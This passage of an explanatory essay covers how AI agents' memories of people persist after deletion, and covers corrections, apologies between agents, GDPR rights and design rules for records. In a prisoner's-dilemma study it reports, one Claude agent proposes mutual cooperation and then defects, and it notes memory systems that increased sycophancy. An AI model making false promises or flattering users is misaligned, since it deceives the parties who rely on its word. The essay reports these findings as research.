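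An old quarrel is irrelevant to most later questions, and the *PersistBench* results are a reason not to rely on a model to ignore it. However, the benchmark wasn't designed to measure grudges, and it didn't test agents that use tools.

### Deleting a record

Deleting a note may remove only one copy of it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three commercial assistants. A user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and the fact reappeared in the next exchange. Another user removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories, but Copilot mentioned it again because the old chat still contained it. In Gemini, a user deleted the messages that named their city, but the model's later replies still revealed the city. Each example is a single demonstration, and the companies may have changed their products since Ohrimenko reported the problem to them.

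In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent could still reveal a secret after the original message was deleted. They put an invented secret in the agent's memory, let the software copy it into a summary, deleted the original message and then asked for the secret. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, gave the exact secret in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 built from unfamiliar templates. To rule out lucky guesses, they repeated the procedure without ever supplying the secret, and the model never gave it.

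The experiment measures how readily a model uses a copy that survives. It can't show how often real products leave copies behind, because the researchers built the summary by joining messages word for word and deliberately left it in place. Three small models also reconstructed between 62% and 99% of the secrets without a complete copy, when the memory held the three parts of a secret in separate records, along with a rule for combining them.

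Tests of whether a deletion worked can miss a secret that is still recoverable. When two of the models answered in a format that the scoring program couldn't read, the official recovery rate was zero, although about three quarters of their replies contained the secret. Asking about a deleted secret can also put it back in memory. After Qwen had recovered a secret, it gave it again in a fresh session 64 times out of 76 if it hadn't saved what it found, and all 76 times if it had.

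A judgement of a person may be harder to remove than a code, because many ordinary messages can support it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) hid 456 secrets in invented conversations that averaged 2,893 turns. For each secret, some messages stated it outright and about eight others together implied it. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing the firm's owner, and a dinner booking the owner's spouse.

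After the researchers deleted the explicit statement, a model given the surviving evidence could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets, depending on the memory system and the model. They then had a language model choose ten more messages to delete, which lowered the range to between 39% and 76%. Five well-chosen deletions would have been enough to protect any one of the secrets. But the software found candidates by searching for text related to the deletion request, and it often missed evidence about other people or firms.

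An assistant that no longer mentions something may therefore still be able to work it out. In one of the simpler memory systems, the assistant's own searches found enough to answer only 8% to 11% of the questions after the extra deletions, but 41% to 46% of the secrets were still recoverable. Similarly, if the billing company deletes the verdict "hostile" but keeps the transcript, the same verdict could appear in the next summary. Nobody could check whether the verdict was fair if the company kept it and deleted the transcript.

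### Tracing the copies

The usual remedy is to record which older entries each new entry was based on. When Saleh and colleagues deleted every summary that drew on the secret and rebuilt it from the remaining messages, the models could recover none of it. Their software had a complete record of every summary's sources, which a real company may not have.

Ohrimenko proposes a strict rule for deletion. When software deletes a message, it must also delete every reply the model wrote with that message in its context window, every reply based on those replies, and so on. If an assistant reads its whole history each time it replies, deleting an early message would delete nearly everything after it. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, avoids this by showing the model only the most relevant messages.

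An agent can also honour a request to forget with much less damage to its other memories if it summarises conversations a few turns at a time. Lin and colleagues report results from LinEra, a system that makes everything derived from a deleted message unreadable. Deleting 1% of conversation turns erased 73% of the derived memories when the software summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time. The agent's score on later questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8 in the first case and from 31.8 to 30.7 in the second.

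None of these experiments followed a record into another agent's store. Lin and colleagues list shared stores, search indexes and audit logs among the places where copies can survive. A company could require its own agents to pass on deletions as well as notes. But if a note has reached someone else's agent or a public website, the company can only ask for its removal.

### Correcting a record and adding new evidence

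Deleting a false record leaves the agent knowing nothing about the customer, but a customer who was right about the bill deserves a correction. A note such as "charged twice on 4 March; company confirmed the error in July" explains the angry message and prevents a model from drawing the old conclusion again.

A correction has to replace the old claim, or the agent will find both. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system, Kumiho, that keeps every version of a record, marks one as current and leaves the others out of ordinary searches. An auditor could still look up what the agent had on file at an earlier date. The survey also warns that a claim in someone's profile can remain active after the software has removed the conversation that supported it, so the software has to correct the profile as well.

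Telling the agent about the mistake may not be enough. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, the agent's reliance on a claim fell by less than three percentage points when users took it back in conversation. If the company and the customer still disagree about what happened, the fairest record contains both accounts and marks the matter as disputed.

Even an accurate bad record can matter less as good conduct accumulates. Suppose a report multiplies the odds that a customer is an abuser by 5, and that abusers complete an ordinary order 90% as often as honest customers. Each ordinary order then multiplies the odds by 0.9, and 16 of them cancel the report's effect, because 0.9¹⁶ is just under a fifth. This fits the earlier experiments in which models cooperated more after researchers filled their history with good rounds.

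But many memory systems are more likely to save a quarrel than an uneventful order, and in those systems the 16 orders would never count. An agent that refuses all the customer's requests also prevents them from building a better record. Such a customer needs either an expiry date on the agent's stance or a chance to prove themselves in a small, low-risk transaction.

### Apologies and compensation between agents

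*From Apology to Action* examined whether language-model agents apologise after a dispute and whether they cooperate afterwards. The researchers told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and chose whether to cooperate in the next round. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also compensate the other by taking over some of its penalty points. The study produced 8,640 records of these exchanges.

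GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised after defecting and rarely after cooperating. Mistral Large 3 apologised almost every time the other side had exploited it. When it had no information about earlier rounds, all 30 of those apologies led to mutual defection.

The results below cover cases where one agent defected against a cooperator and then apologised. The last two columns come from the experiment with compensation.

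| Model | Offender then cooperated | Victim then cooperated | Offender paid compensation | Both cooperated after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

For two of the models, an apology was a good predictor of what the offender would do next, but victims often didn't forgive the offender. Cooperation followed every time GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents paid compensation. With Claude, cooperation was less common after compensation. Both sides cooperated after 3 of the 14 apologies that came with compensation and 9 of the 16 that didn't. The agents chose whether to pay, so these figures don't show that compensation affected cooperation. Some messages were also unreliable. In one exchange,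 a Claude agent proposed that both sides cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated.

Both parties were always agents, and neither could keep a record of the other after the exchange. The study is therefore poor evidence of what happens when a person apologises to an agent that has stored a note about them. The apology might improve the rest of the conversation but leave the note unchanged.

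An apology alone should not always change the agent's note about a customer. If fraudsters apologise as readily as honest customers, an apology doesn't change the odds of fraud. Returning a refund is better evidence because it undoes the gain. It also gives the agent an event to record, whereas "customer seemed sorry" would be another guess about character.

### What European law gives people

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers records about identifiable people. You can ask an organisation for a copy of what it holds about you, have inaccurate data corrected and, in some circumstances, have data erased. If you dispute a record's accuracy, you can ask the organisation to restrict its use of the record while it checks. You can ask for a copy of your data without knowing that a particular note exists, so the billing customer could have found the word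 "hostile" this way.

In early 2026, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, which tells organisations to design agent memory so that people can exercise their data protection rights. It also describes activity logs as a kind of shadow memory, because they can collect prompts and inferences about people from many different tasks.

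The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* points out that an organisation has to be able to find everything a request covers. That is difficult if agents have summarised and copied a note without recording where it came from. *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, adds that the authority wants strict retention periods and separate memories for different users and purposes.

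The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a British regulator, published a report on agents in January 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, the ICO warns that complicated data flows could make people's rights harder to exercise, and holds organisations responsible for the agents they use. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report isn't formal guidance.

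The GDPR also limits decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions, such as when a contract requires such a decision, but the person can then usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Refusing someone a loan would normally count as a serious effect, but giving them a curt answer probably wouldn't, even if the same note caused both.

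These limits may still apply when a company passes its assessment to another company. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In February 2025 the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of how such a procedure used their data. Similar reasoning could apply to a "fraud risk" label that several companies' agents rely on, though both cases were about credit assessments.

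The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so someone who runs OpenClaw at home and keeps unflattering notes on a neighbour may have no duty to show or correct them. AEPD leaves household use out of its guidance but notes that such use may still raise compliance questions. The Court of Justice decided in 2003 that the household exemption doesn't cover publishing personal data on the open internet, so it would be a weak defence for the owner of an agent that posted an attack on someone. A company that supplies the software or hosts the memory for household users can also have its own duties.

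### Design rules and the evidence for them

Developers could build several safeguards against unfair or outdated stances into an agent. Researchers have tested few of them on the treatment of people.

| Rule | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| **Store events apart from verdicts** | Indirect. In one experiment, three memory systems produced more sycophancy than the original chats did |
| **Keep provenance** | Tested for deletion. Saleh and colleagues recovered no secrets when the record of origins was complete |
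| **Give negative entries an expiry date** | Proposed; no published test appears to measure its effect on grudges |
| **Share evidence, not labels** | Indirect. Agents in gossip games cooperated more with full messages than with a bare 1 or 0 |
| **Show the person the record** | EU law requires organisations to do this on request; its effect on errors is unmeasured |
| **Require human review before serious action** | EU law requires it for some decisions. Anthropic's reviewers overturned 11% of the bans that users appealed |

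The rule about events and verdicts probably matters most, because several of the others depend on it. Human review, for example, is of little use if the reviewer sees only a label and has no evidence to examine, such as the courier's photograph. AEPD warns of automation bias, in which people accept a system's output without examining it enough.

Some of the rules conflict. A detailed record of where each entry came from could preserve what a person asked a company to delete. Lin and colleagues suggest that software can record which entries depended on a deleted source without keeping the source's contents. Showing people their records may also show fraudsters which evidence exposed them. A company could withhold its detection methods but still disclose the events it believes took place.

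Users want different amounts of control over an AI's memory. Among the people Guo and colleagues interviewed, one wanted an AI to ask every time before it used a memory, while others cared more about being able to inspect, correct and delete what it had stored. These controls don't help people remembered by someone else's agent unless its owner gives them access.

### Whether forgiveness invites repeat abuse

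One objection to letting records expire is that a patient abuser can wait and then start again. Models of reputation support part of this objection, since people have less reason to behave well when they can easily recover a good name.

An agent can meet it by making refusals last longer when more is at stake. Take the shop whose agent handles claims for lost parcels. Among strangers, 3% of claims are fraudulent. One customer has a record that is eight times as common among fraudsters as among honest people. Suppose that the extra suspicion halves with every year that passes without trouble, so the record counts eightfold at first, 4.5-fold after one year and 2.75-fold after two. As before, serving an honest customer is worth 1, asking for confirmation costs an honest customer 0.1 and stops half of the fraudsters, and a successful fraud costs *L*. After *t* years, refusing is still better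 than asking as long as

(3/97) × (1 + 7 × 2^(−*t*)) > 0.9/(0.5*L*).

| Loss from one successful fraud | How long the agent should refuse |
|---|---|
| 9 | about 4 months |
| 20 | about 22 months |
| 50 | about 5 years and 5 months |

When the refusal ends, the agent asks for confirmation, as it does with strangers, so fraudsters who wait out the refusal still face a check that stops half of them. If the customer then makes another false claim with equally strong evidence against it, and each record fades separately, the next refusal in the first row lasts about two years instead of four months. An honest customer with a mistaken record is refused for months rather than permanently.

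The halving time is invented, and a company would have to estimate it from how often past offenders reoffend. The scheme also fails if the fraudster can open a new account.

Rudeness needs much less than this, because another angry message does little harm. Anthropic's published guidance lets Claude openly set boundaries with users who are insulting or persistently abusive. Since August 2025, some Claude models have also been able to end an abusive conversation as a last resort, after which the user can immediately start a new one. The user can see both responses, and neither outlasts the conversation. An agent could reasonably let a note such as "hostile, keep replies brief" expire at the end of the conversation too.
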